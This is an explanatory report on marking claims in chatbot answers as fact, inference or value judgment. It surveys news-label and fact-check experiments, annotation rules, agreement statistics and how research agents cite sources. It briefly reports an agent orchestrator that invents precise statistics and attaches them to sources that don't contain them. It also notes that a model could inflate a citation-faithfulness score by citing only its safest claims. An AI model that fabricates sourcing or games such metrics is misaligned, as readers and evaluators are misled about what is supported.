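In *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022) ran two online experiments to test whether labels help. Readers paid little attention to the labels, which did not change how credible they found a story. In the second experiment, more readers remembered the label when it explained the type of story, and they were better at recommending which label the story should have.

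Manafy (2019), in *Story labels alone won't restore trust*, gives figures from what appear to be the same experiments. Overall, 45% of people did not notice whether their article had a label. Only 24% correctly recalled a label in the usual place above the story, compared with 66% when the label was inside the story and came with a definition. The two labels differed in both position and wording, so either could explain the gap.

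Most people said "news" when asked what the label had been. A reader who misses an opinion label therefore seems to assume the piece is news reporting. Someone who misses a value-judgment mark in a chatbot's answer could easily make the same mistake.

In an experiment reported in *The effects of transparency cues on news source credibility online* (Otis, 2022), people found a news outlet more credible when its opinion pieces had labels, apparently because the labels helped them tell its news from its opinion. This held for liberals and conservatives alike. The 389 participants saw four pages of imitation Google results, each with three story previews. The stories came from CNN, Fox News or no named outlet, the headlines leaned left or right, and the opinion pieces either had labels or did not.

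A second experiment mixed stories from several outlets, which is closer to a real results page. *The Effects of Opinion Labels on News Source Credibility Online*, the dissertation that covers both experiments, reports that making the labels more or less prominent had no effect on the 275 participants. They may not have kept track of which outlet published which story.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because Peacock and colleagues asked about the story and Otis asked about the outlet. A label may barely change how readers judge the story it is on but still make the publisher look more honest. If this carries over to chatbots, a developer could increase trust in its product by adding marks, even if readers ignored most of them and perhaps even if the marks were wrong.

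### The implied truth effect

Labels can also change how people see unlabeled items. In late 2016 Facebook announced that it would tag some stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so most false stories get no tag. A reader who sees an untagged story may conclude that someone has checked it and found it true. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed that a perfectly rational reader would make a version of this mistake.

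Their second experiment showed each person 32 headlines, half of them true. Suppose fact-checkers correctly check 12 of the true headlines and 12 of the false ones, and stamp "FALSE" on the 12 false ones. That leaves 20 headlines without a stamp, and 16 of those are true. A reader who started by giving every headline a 50% chance of being true should now give each unstamped one $16/20$, or 80%. This reasoning is correct, but it also raises the reader's estimate for the four false headlines that nobody checked from 50% to 80%.

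More generally, let $p$ be the reader's starting belief that a headline is true, $c$ the chance that someone has checked it, and $e$ the chance that a checker gets it wrong. A true headline escapes a warning unless someone checks it and makes an error, so it goes without one with probability $1 - ce$. A false headline goes without one with probability $1 - c(1-e)$. By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief in a headline without a warning should be

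$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no warning}) = \frac{p(1-ce)}{p(1-ce) + (1-p)\,(1-c(1-e))}$$

This is higher than $p$ whenever checkers are right more often than wrong. The increase depends on how many headlines the reader thinks checkers look at. If $p$ is 50% but the reader thinks checkers look at only one headline in ten and get one in ten of those wrong, belief rises only to about 52%.

The formula also suggests a remedy. If checkers stamp "TRUE" on the 12 true headlines they checked, only eight headlines have no stamp, four true and four false. A missing stamp then means only that nobody checked the headline, so the reader's belief that it is true should stay at 50%.

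In the first experiment, Pennycook and colleagues showed 24 headlines to 5,271 people recruited online. Half the people saw no tags. The rest saw Facebook's "disputed" tag on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who saw no tags gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220. The other group gave tagged false headlines 0.187 and untagged ones 0.229. They rated true headlines 0.542, compared with 0.530 in the group without tags. These effects are tiny, perhaps because many people didn't notice or understand the tag.

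The second experiment used a much more obvious stamp, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants all sometimes shared political content on social media. Pennycook and colleagues told them that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines and explained what a missing stamp meant. They then asked which stories people would consider sharing:

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
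|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

As the argument predicts, false headlines without a stamp did better when others were stamped "FALSE", and the advantage disappeared when true headlines got stamps too. When asked afterwards, 38.3% of the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps thought that headlines without a stamp had passed a check, compared with 16.0% of the group that saw both stamps.

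The remedy has a drawback that the formula doesn't predict. When both stamps were used, people became less willing to share unstamped stories, including true ones that nobody had checked. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that people share for reasons other than accuracy.

If too few false headlines get a warning, warnings can do more harm than good overall. Suppose a warning lowers belief in a false headline by $W$, a missing warning raises it by $U$, and checkers catch a share $f$ of false headlines. The two effects balance when $fW = (1-f)U$, so the break-even share is

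$$f = \frac{U}{W + U}$$

For sharing in the second experiment, $W$ is 13.7 points and $U$ is 6.4 points, which gives 32%. The accuracy ratings in the first experiment give about 21%, and Pennycook and colleagues give a third. All three estimates assume that the effects stay the same size as coverage falls, but the formula implies that $U$ would shrink if readers knew how little had been checked.

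A survey experiment found no such effect. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *Assessing the Effect of News Source Ratings on News Content* (2018) describes a test in which 2,010 US adults rated the accuracy of twelve headlines. Some of them saw a green, red or "not yet rated" mark for the source of each headline. Two of the six false headlines were marked "not yet rated", and their average accuracy rating fell slightly, from 2.81 to 2.72 on a five-point scale. The effect may have been absent because every headline had a mark, so nobody had to guess what a missing one meant. The source ratings came from NewsGuard, a company that Knight funds.

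Such ratings may achieve less in ordinary use. In 2020 another group of researchers encouraged a random sample of more than 3,000 people to install NewsGuard's browser extension. According to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, the ratings did little on average to improve the quality of the news people read and did not reduce their misperceptions.

The effect also appears with images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with pictures that AI had generated or altered. Labels on three of these six made people less likely to think that the events in the labelled pictures had happened. They also made people slightly more likely to believe the unlabelled pictures, an increase about a fifth the size of that drop. The increase was clearest for authentic photographs,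 which would make it less harmful, but the sample was too small to be sure of this pattern. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment with a more worrying result, in which labels on AI images made people more willing to believe false claims that accompanied human-made images.

### From articles to claims

A label on a whole article doesn't distinguish between the kinds of claims in it. The editorial "Cut the limit now" would surely cite the 14 recorded crashes, and its opinion label would apply to that number too. Given how Pew's respondents treated factual statements that they took for opinions, some readers might dismiss the number along with the argument. Marking each claim separately avoids this. It also identifies guesses in news reports, which newsrooms generally don't label.

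*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises research by Clayton and colleagues, who found that labels on specific false headlines worked better than a general warning about false news. The general warning lowered belief in true stories as well. A notice under a chat window that the model can make mistakes is a general warning of this kind.

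The implied truth effect should disappear if every claim has a mark. Developers may prefer to mark only inferences and value judgments, because this keeps the answer tidier, but readers will then take unmarked claims as facts. Suppose an answer contains ten facts and ten inferences, and the model marks only eight of the inferences. A reader who takes all twelve unmarked claims as facts will be right about ten of them but will mistake two inferences for facts.

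Marking facts as well doesn't solve this on its own. If the model must mark every claim and can't recognise those two inferences, it will probably mark them as facts, which is worse than leaving them unmarked. A fourth mark for "not classified", like Gallup's "not yet rated", would give the model another option.

But more marks only help if readers can tell them apart. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested two labels, "AI-generated" and "Misleading". The first describes how a picture was made and the second warns of harm, but they lowered belief by almost the same amount (0.091 and 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1). People seem to have taken both as a general signal to be careful. Readers might also treat inference and value marks the same way, even though the first calls for checking the reasoning and the second for consulting their own values. A short definition of each mark might help, as definitions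 seem to have done inside news stories, but it would be impractical for a model to repeat them beside every claim in a long answer.

The biggest difference between a newspaper's opinion labels and a model's marks is who applies them. Editors rarely mislabel a piece, because they commissioned it and know what it is. A model has to judge each claim it writes, and it will make mistakes that readers may not allow for. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three experiments with 1,313 people and found that participants relied on warning labels when deciding which news to trust, even when the labels were wrong. Horne and Nevo think people formed this habit where humans write the labels and mostly get them right. Readers could trust a model's marks out of the same habit, even if the marks are less accurate.

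A model's marks might mislead even readers who distrust the model. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) reports that trust in the source of a warning mattered to some degree in most earlier studies, though the size of the effect varied. But *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that Martel and Rand found that fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false stories even among people who distrust fact-checkers. People may follow the three marks less closely than those labels, because the marks show only the kind of claim, not whether it is true.

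People's politics affect which claims they regard as facts, so a chatbot would mark as value judgments some claims that some of its users consider plain facts. Those users may think the model is taking the other side. Newspapers mostly avoid this problem because they put the opinion label on their own columnists' work, and a columnist's supporters have little reason to object.

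## Writing rules that decide which mark a claim gets

Developers need written rules for marking claims before training begins, because people have to mark the example answers a model learns from. If each person follows their own rules, the model will learn to mark claims inconsistently. Developers can test the rules by checking whether two people who use them separately give the same claims the same marks. Written rules also help a developer explain a mark to a user who thinks a chatbot has marked a plain fact as a value judgment.

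### Splitting an answer into claims

Labellers first have to agree on what the claims are, and often they don't. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025), three linguists annotated the same 100 sentences from the Israeli parliament and all found the same set of claims in only 65.

A sentence can be split into smaller and smaller claims with no natural place to stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags. It contains one claim about each state, but it could be split further, down to "California exists". Labellers who are assigning marks can stop splitting when neighbouring claims would get the same mark for the same reason, and let those claims share it.

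Metropolitansky and Larson built a program called Claimify, which uses a language model to extract checkable claims from chatbot answers. It works through an answer one sentence at a time, looking at the user's question and the surrounding sentences for context:

1. It drops any sentence that contains nothing verifiable. If a sentence mixes verifiable and unverifiable content, it rewrites the sentence to keep only the verifiable part. For example, it kept the claim that an explosion can spin a neutron star up to 600 times a second but removed the phrase "mind blowing speeds".
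2. It looks for sentences with more than one possible meaning. If a group of readers would probably agree on the right one, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning clear. Otherwise it sets the whole sentence aside, which happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with the models they tried.
3. It turns what remains into claims that make sense alone, with square brackets around anything it filled in from context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

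Claimify's brackets are worth copying because they show which words the program inferred. Its first step needs changing because it removes opinions, which Claimify's fact-checking users don't need but a marked answer has to keep. For example, Claimify cut the closing words "reflecting the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization" from a sentence about styles of Islamic calligraphy. A labeller would keep those words and mark them.

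Mixed sentences cause much of the difficulty. Metropolitansky and Larson scored how well the extracted claims covered the verifiable content and left out the rest. The full program scored 83.7 out of 100. It scored 74.7 when it could drop whole sentences but not rewrite mixed ones, and 54.4 without the first step.

Some mixed sentences are also ambiguous. In "The police chief described the crashes, highlighting the need for a lower limit," the chief may have called for a lower limit, which would be a fact about the chief, or the writer may have added that part, which would make it a value judgment. Labellers can't choose a mark until they know which, so a model that writes marked answers should avoid this construction.

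Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. Suppose an article describes a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulation. A program might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker could then find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare and call the claim false, although the article was right. Similarly, "A 30 km/h limit would prevent about one injury crash a year" is an estimate for Mill Road, but by itself it seems to apply to roads in general.

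Metropolitansky and Larson suggest adding all the missing context to a claim and seeing whether the fact-checker's verdict changes. If it doesn't, the claim didn't need the added context. For example, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount needs no more detail, because only one court fits. Labellers can test a mark the same way, by checking whether more context would change it. The list item "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a report of what some company has done, and only the line above the list shows which. So labellers should read the whole answer before they mark any of it.

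### The order of questions

Labellers can then put each claim through three questions:

1. Does the claim depend on a standard of what is good, bad, better or right? If it does, give it the value mark. If part of it doesn't depend on the standard, split that part off and take it to the next question. If the sentence won't split, give it both marks.
2. Could evidence settle the claim, even if nobody has collected that evidence yet? If not, leave it as "not classified".
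3. Does the model have direct support for the claim? If it does, give it the fact mark. If the model had to reason its way there, give it the inference mark.

To answer the question about values, a labeller can ask whether two people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about the claim. Words such as "dangerous" make this hard to judge, so they need their own rules. In the question about evidence, "settle" means resolve by the standards of an ordinary investigation, not with absolute certainty.

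Labellers ask about values first because evidence is relevant to most value judgments. A labeller who began with evidence would look at the 14 crashes, decide that evidence could settle whether Mill Road is dangerous, and never ask how much danger is too much. But a labeller looking for values can find them in almost any claim, even in the choice of "crash" over "accident". A claim therefore counts as a value judgment only if it depends on a standard. The claim that police recorded 14 crashes doesn't, because replacing "crash" with "accident" doesn't change how many they recorded.

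The questions give the claims in the Mill Road answer the same marks as before. Neither the crash count nor the estimate of prevented crashes depends on a standard of value, and evidence could settle both. They differ only on the question about support, because the police report gives the count but no document contains the estimate.

The labeller splits "The road is dangerous" into an inference (people are more likely to get hurt there than on most roads) and a value judgment (that risk is too high). The labeller marks "The council should lower the limit" as a value judgment without splitting it. This sentence also relies on the risk estimate, but that estimate has its own sentence and mark.

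To judge whether a source supports a claim, labellers need the documents the model had as well as its answer. Even then, it can be hard to tell.

Labellers' own opinions can also influence which mark they choose. In the first study in *Metacognitive Labeling of Contentious Claims*, 211 students rated 50 statements such as "Hard work pays off". The more they agreed with a statement, the more factual they tended to rate it (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlations in the second study were weaker, between 0.27 and 0.35. The rulebook should tell labellers to ignore whether they agree with a claim, and they can check themselves by reversing it. Evidence that could settle "A lower limit would prevent crashes" could also settle "A lower limit would not prevent crashes".

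### Rulings on hard cases

| Claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| At least one more injury crash will happen within two years | Inference |
| Crashes fell because the council built a crossing | Inference |
| Smoking causes lung cancer | Fact |
| Police count a crash as an injury crash if anyone gets hurt | Fact |
| Mill Road had an average of 2.8 injury crashes a year | Inference |
| Critics call the lower limit unfair | Fact |
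| Police recorded 14 injury crashes (a clerk's typing error for 41) | Fact |
| Drivers will obey the new limit (assumed but not written) | None until the model writes it |

Researchers disagree about how to classify predictions. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) counts them as propositions of fact. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) studies commonsense statements that came with a definition of "fact". That definition covers "It will be sunny next Tuesday", because people will be able to check it. But Metropolitansky and Larson told their labellers that speculation about the future is not verifiable.

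The claim "It will be sunny on Tuesday" gets the inference mark because nobody has observed Tuesday's weather yet, even though evidence will eventually settle the claim. The mark is the same if the model copied the prediction from a forecaster and states it as its own, because the claim then relies on the forecaster's reasoning. "The weather service forecasts sun on Tuesday" can get the fact mark because it only reports the forecast.

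Causal claims often contain an inference in a single word, such as "because". Council records may show that a crossing opened in 2023 and that crashes then fell, but they don't show that the crossing caused the fall, since traffic may have fallen too. If the model drew that connection itself, the claim is an inference. If a study drew it, the model can name the study and mark the report of its finding as fact. The same rule applies to claims about what would have happened otherwise, such as "Without the crossing there would have been three more crashes".

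The rough, machine-assigned labels from Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that marking claims by their form would often give the wrong mark. The rules would be simpler, with every number marked as a fact, every cause as an inference and every "should" as a value judgment. But while 85% of the statistical claims were labeled directly verifiable, only 47% of the causal claims were labeled as needing expert interpretation or inference to check, and only 63% of the normative claims were labeled unverifiable.

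"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a causal claim that should be marked as fact. The model found it in sources that report near-universal agreement among experts, and marking it as an inference would wrongly suggest that the model had worked it out. A source has to report the agreement. If the model concluded that experts agree after reading five papers, that conclusion is an inference.

The drawback of this ruling is that it makes the fact mark depend partly on how strong the agreement is, which is close to making it depend on confidence. A stricter rulebook could require the model to always name who reached the conclusion, but this would make answers longer. Agreement also doesn't turn a value judgment into a fact. Even if it is a fact that most economists oppose a tax, "The tax is a bad idea" is still a value judgment.

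The mark for a definition depends on its kind. The definition in the table describes how the police use a term, which a reader can look up, so it gets the fact mark. If the model writes "By 'serious' I mean a hospital stay", the sentence is neither true nor false, so it stays unclassified. "A safe street is one where children can play" promotes a standard, so it gets the value mark.

People find such distinctions hard. *Emo, love and god*, a study of the crowd-written Urban Dictionary, asked three workers whether each definition gave a meaning, an opinion or both. Pairs of workers agreed 69% of the time, but kappa was only 0.21, which implies that chance would have produced about 61% agreement. All three workers disagreed about a definition that describes law school as four years of reading and writing after which you still can't call yourself "doctor". Definitions in a police report should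 be easier to classify because they are less likely to be jokes.

The average of 2.8 crashes a year is an inference, even though it is only 14 divided by five, because the police report doesn't contain that figure. The calculation also involves a choice of years, and models sometimes get arithmetic wrong. Writing "14 crashes in five years, or 2.8 a year" shows the reader how small the step is. A rounded or reworded claim can still be marked as fact, because a reader can confirm it by looking at the source. If the report gives the average, the model can mark it as fact.

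"Critics call the lower limit unfair" is a claim about what critics say, and a newspaper article could support it directly. The model has to attribute the opinion to the critics. Copilot failed to make this kind of attribution when it repeated a politician's view of NATO as fact. The wording also has to show which parts of a sentence the attribution covers. Claimify set aside one sentence that began "According to CNN" and ended with a prediction about solar power, partly because the prediction could have been CNN's or the writer's.

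The verb also affects which mark a claim gets. "Critics point out that the limit is unfair" commits the writer to the opinion, so it needs a value mark as well. "It is considered unfair" doesn't identify who holds the opinion. Goldin and colleagues have annotators record when a sentence leaves out who did something, because speakers often leave this out to avoid commitment. If a model can't identify who considers the limit unfair, it has no direct support for the claim.

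A false claim can be correctly marked as fact. Suppose the true figure is 41, but a clerk wrote 14 in the report that the model read. If the model writes 14, it has direct support for that number, so the fact mark is correct even though the number is wrong. If the report has 41 and the model writes 14, both the number and the mark are wrong. A rulebook should treat these as different errors because better marking can fix only the second. If the model has seen evidence that the report is mistaken, it should say so, whatever mark the claim gets.

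The Mill Road estimate depends on an unstated assumption that drivers will slow down. Labellers can't mark an assumption that isn't in the text, and if they add missing claims themselves, they will disagree even more about how many claims there are. The rulebook can instead borrow from Directive 203 and require the model to state any assumption the conclusion depends on.

The best place for an assumption is in the claim that relies on it, as in "If drivers slow down as much as they did in other towns, a 30 km/h limit would prevent about one injury crash a year" *(inference)*. In a separate sentence, the assumption would need its own mark, and none of the three fits. Someone quoting the estimate might also leave the assumption out.

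### How well people agree on similar schemes

Researchers have measured how well people agree when they use rules like these, though never with exactly these three marks:

| Study | What people labelled | Choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Sentences in chatbot answers | Contains a factual claim or not | 0.72 |
| Goldin and colleagues | Claims in parliamentary speech | Worth checking, not worth checking, not a factual proposition | 0.58 |
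| Chen and colleagues | Posts on a debate forum | Fact, value, policy | 0.45 |
| *Emo, love and god* | Urban Dictionary definitions | Meaning, opinion, both | 0.21 |

The 0.72 is Krippendorff's alpha, and the other figures are versions of kappa, which has the same scale. The texts and choices differ too much for a strict ranking, but it makes sense that a yes-or-no question about evidence had the highest agreement.

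Practice also helped. The three labellers in Metropolitansky and Larson's study reached an agreement of only 0.44 on their first nine answers. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.54 on nine more, and then 0.72 on the remaining 378. They could also flag sentences they were unsure about, and agreement was 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both labellers felt confident. A developer could use such flags to find rules that need rewriting and to leave doubtful claims out of the training examples. The labellers were one author and two colleagues, so people hired for the job may need more practice.

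Chen and colleagues used a scheme from debating textbooks that separates propositions of fact (how the world is), value (what is good or bad) and policy (what people should do). They gave each post a single label based on its core claim, meaning whatever the poster was ultimately trying to prove, so a post full of statistics that ends in a moral conclusion is a value post. Two of the researchers labelled 100 posts and reached a kappa of 0.45. Some of their disagreement may have been about which claim was the core one, which labellers don't have to decide if they mark every claim separately.

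Agreement between two language models that labelled all the posts was 0.75. The models may share labelling patterns that people don't have, so this doesn't show that the rules are clear. Agreement between one of them, GPT-5.1, and the two researchers was lower, at 0.45 with one and 0.68 with the other.

Goldin and colleagues record much more about each claim: its type, how confident the speaker sounds, any source the speaker mentions, and details such as quantities and dates. This separates type, source and confidence, but gives annotators many more chances to disagree. The three annotators found the same claims in 65 sentences. They agreed on every detail about time in 92% of those sentences, about quantities in 68%, and about the speaker's stance in only 35%. This is a strict test, since highlighting one extra character counts as a disagreement.

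The kappa of 0.58 is for the main question, whether a claim is worth checking, and it excludes the 35 sentences that the annotators split into claims differently. All three annotators gave the same answer for 37 of the other 65, so they agreed on both the claims and the answer in 37 of 100 sentences. Anyone testing a rulebook for marks should also report this kind of combined figure, because a model has to get both steps right. However, whether a claim is worth checking depends partly on its importance, which labellers don't have to judge when they assign the three marks.

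The labels that Nguyen and colleagues used are interesting because three of them resemble the three questions. Online workers sorted 4,407 statements in several ways, including these:

| Choice | Number of statements |
|---|---|
| Normative or positive (about how the world is) | 3,191 or 1,216 |
| Opinion or fact | 2,805 or 1,602 |
| Reasoning or knowledge | 2,735 or 1,672 |

There are 386 more normative statements than opinions, so at least 386 statements count as both normative and factual. Some of these probably count as both because the definition of "normative" includes social conventions. "It is rude to jump the line" can express disapproval or report a custom, which evidence could confirm or refute. A rulebook should require a choice between "It is wrong" and "Most people here think it is rude".

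A claim gets the inference mark if the writer reached it by reasoning, even if the sentence doesn't show that reasoning. If a writer works out the time from the position of the sun, both "The sun is in the east, therefore it is morning" and "It is morning" get the mark, although the second looks like knowledge.

### How many marks, and on which claims

Three marks tell readers more than two, although two would be easier to apply. A developer who marked claims only as checkable or not might hope for agreement of around 0.72, but readers would see the same mark on a crash count they can look up and on an estimate whose assumptions they should question. Separating facts from everything else would be no better, because forecasts would get the same mark as moral opinions. Most people in Pew's survey grouped them that way when they had only two choices.

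A five-mark system could add marks for recommendations and assumptions. Both would be useful to readers, since a recommendation usually combines a value judgment with a prediction, and assumptions don't fit the existing marks. But two marks have only one boundary to argue over, while three have three and five have ten. Some of those boundaries will be easy, since few people would confuse a crash count with a recommendation. Readers would still have to learn all five marks, and even with only two labels, the German Instagram users in the study of AI labels responded almost identically to both. Nobody appears to have tested two, three and five marks on the same text.

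Merging categories doesn't always improve agreement beyond chance. Suppose the two researchers who labelled forum posts used each label about as often as GPT-5.1 did across all the posts (28.0% "fact", 44.7% "value" and 27.3% "policy"). They would agree on about 35% of posts by chance, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean that they actually agreed on about 64%.

Merging value and policy into one mark removes disagreement between the two but raises chance agreement to about 60%. Kappa would rise to about 0.56 if half of the labellers' disagreements were between value and policy, but fall to about 0.41 if only a third were. A developer therefore has to check which categories labellers confuse before deciding which to merge.

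It makes sense for the developer to have labellers record the finer categories but show readers only three marks, plus "not classified". If five marks later turn out to be useful, the developer will already have the labels and won't have to label everything again.

Labellers should mark every claim, including facts, and skip only lines that make no claim, such as "There are several reasons for this:". If they marked only inferences and value judgments, a missing mark in the training examples could mean that the claim is a fact, that the labeller overlooked it, or that it isn't a claim at all. The drawback is that marking facts makes answers much more cluttered, since 63% of the sentences in the Copilot answers that Metropolitansky and Larson studied contained a factual claim.

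The developer can then decide which marks to display. The Mill Road answer is short enough to show all of them. In a long answer, the screen could hide the fact marks until the reader asks for them, with a note explaining that the model has direct support for unmarked claims. The "not classified" marks would need to stay visible, or readers would take those claims for facts.

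## Telling a reported fact from the model's own inference

The last question in the decision order is whether the model has direct support for a claim, and it is the hardest to answer from the text. The same sentence can be a fact or an inference, depending on whether the model read it or worked it out, as with the average of 2.8 crashes a year. Some languages require a writer to mark this difference, but English does not.

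### Languages that mark the source

In linguistics, an *evidential* is a word or ending that shows where information came from, such as the Turkish past-tense endings. By the textbook rule, a speaker who witnessed Ahmet seeing Ali uses "gördü" for "saw", while one who heard about it or worked it out from signs uses "görmüş". Turkish therefore uses one ending for both reports and inferences, whereas Quechua, spoken in the Andes, has separate endings for direct knowledge, hearsay and conjecture. A model writing Quechua would need the hearsay ending for the 14 crashes, since it only read about them, and the conjecture ending for the crash that a lower limit would prevent.

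Turkish speakers don't always follow the textbook rule, and their choice of ending depends partly on how far they trust the source. In an experiment in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, 75 speakers supplied the last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" and "According to the lady next door, the water …". Both sources are second-hand, so the rule predicts the indirect ending for both. But among answers with one of the two endings, 67.7% had the direct one after a trustworthy source, compared with 51.8% after a doubtful one.

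Ten language models, mostly small open ones, did much worse on a larger set of such sentences. In the first test, the share of usable answers ranged from none to 64.5%. Google's Gemma-3-27B shifted in the same direction as people, though it still used the direct ending after most doubtful sources (88.9%, compared with 98.5% after trustworthy ones). Another model, Orbita, shifted the opposite way, and most of the others showed no reliable shift.

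These results provide little evidence about the strongest current models. The result for people is more useful here because it shows that a mark for the source can come to express confidence instead, even when it is part of the grammar. The same could happen to a fact mark if the people who label training examples put it on whatever they feel sure of.

### Linking a claim to a passage

The usual way to show where a claim came from is *attribution*, which means linking the claim to a source that supports it. It takes four steps:

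1. The system searches for documents that match the question and gives the model passages from them.
2. The model writes a claim.
3. The model, or a second program, links the claim to a passage.
4. A person or another model tests whether the passage supports the claim.

The last step usually tests for *entailment*, meaning that anyone who accepted the passage would have to accept the claim. "Officers attended 14 injury collisions on Mill Road between 2021 and 2025" entails that police recorded 14 injury crashes there, but not that speeding caused them.

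Researchers summarise the results with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by one. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant to their claims. Suppose a report on Mill Road makes ten claims that need a citation. Eight have one citation each and two have none. Six of the eight cited passages fully support their claims, one is relevant but falls short, and one is about a different road. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 7/8, or 87.5%.

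A third measure, which *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) calls cited claim faithfulness, covers only the claims with citations. Here it is 6/8, or 75%. A model could raise this figure by citing only its safest claims, but that wouldn't raise its recall. Published "citation accuracy" figures often use this measure, so they aren't comparable with recall.

Most of this method dates from before 2025. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) summarises the early work. Bohnet and colleagues automated the support test in 2022, and the 2023 benchmark ALCE set the citation format that many later studies use. Liu and colleagues found that year that only about half of the sentences AI search engines wrote were fully supported by their citations. The systems they tested have since been replaced.

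### How well research agents cite

A *deep research agent* runs many web searches and writes a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role, most of them leading commercial models of late 2025 and early 2026. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims that cited them. Among the three open models, the lowest share of supported claims was 24%.

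In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) suggest that this gap arises because search systems find passages that resemble the claim. A study of whether a treatment relieves a symptom resembles the claim that it does, even if the study found that it doesn't. Similarly, a paper on lower speed limits would match the Mill Road estimate just as well if it had found no effect.

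When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

Other tests give different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a range of 78–94% from the designers of DeepResearch Bench, which also supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. Rasheed and colleagues cite 40–80% from another test. Both the systems tested and the scoring rules differ. Onweller and colleagues' program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If a writer meant the citation only for the last sentence, the earlier ones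 could fail unfairly.

### Which stage introduces the errors

Many research agents consist of several models that pass text to one another. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three such open-source systems. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

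They sorted the errors into four types:

- The text that a stage received doesn't support the claim (a *hallucination*).
- The claim relies on text that already lacked a citation.
- The stage dropped the citation.
- The stage kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

The claim lacks support only in the first type. In the other three, support exists but the reader can't trace the claim to it. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and 95% of those in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the documents they were based on.

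Copying from one document was the least error-prone step. In AI-Q, only 3.8% of extracted snippets had a problem, compared with 70.8% of sampled sentences in the researcher's notes, which combine several documents. Yet Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. They also trace each error backward and stop at the first stage with a mistake, so they attribute it to the orchestrator even if the researcher also made a mistake.

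Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets in place of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Each raised recall from 64.5% to about 70%, but the standard errors were three to four points, so this gain is uncertain. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction.

These tests handle inferences poorly. The estimate that a 30 km/h limit on Mill Road would prevent about one injury crash a year appears in no document, so a strict judge would call it a hallucination, however carefully the model had reasoned. Researchers who use citation recall to score a model that marks its inferences would need to exclude the marked inferences and check the reasoning behind them separately.

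*HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing this. Each of its 2,000 questions has a chart that links pieces of evidence to intermediate claims and those claims to a conclusion. A report earns credit for its conclusion only if it supports every required intermediate claim. Across 16 models, between 3.8% and 11.5% of reports earned that credit. Most failed earlier, when finding the evidence or building the intermediate claims, although many read well.

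### Claims without a citation

A claim without a citation may still have a source. Writers don't repeat a citation in every sentence, so someone checking a report has to decide whether an earlier one still applies. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into six types, A to F. Type A has its own citation. Types B and C rely on a citation elsewhere in the same paragraph or in an earlier paragraph. Types D to F are structural, internal to the report or impossible to verify.

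The table gives their example, a short passage about solar panels, with the mark that each claim would get under the rules in this report:

| Claim, shortened | DEER type | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Some solar cells passed 45% efficiency in laboratories [1] | A | Fact, if source 1 says so |
| Layers of different materials caused the increase | B, takes [1] from the sentence before | Fact if source 1 reports this as established, otherwise inference |
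| Higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need | C, takes [1] from the paragraph before | Inference |
| The panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane | F, no source | None |

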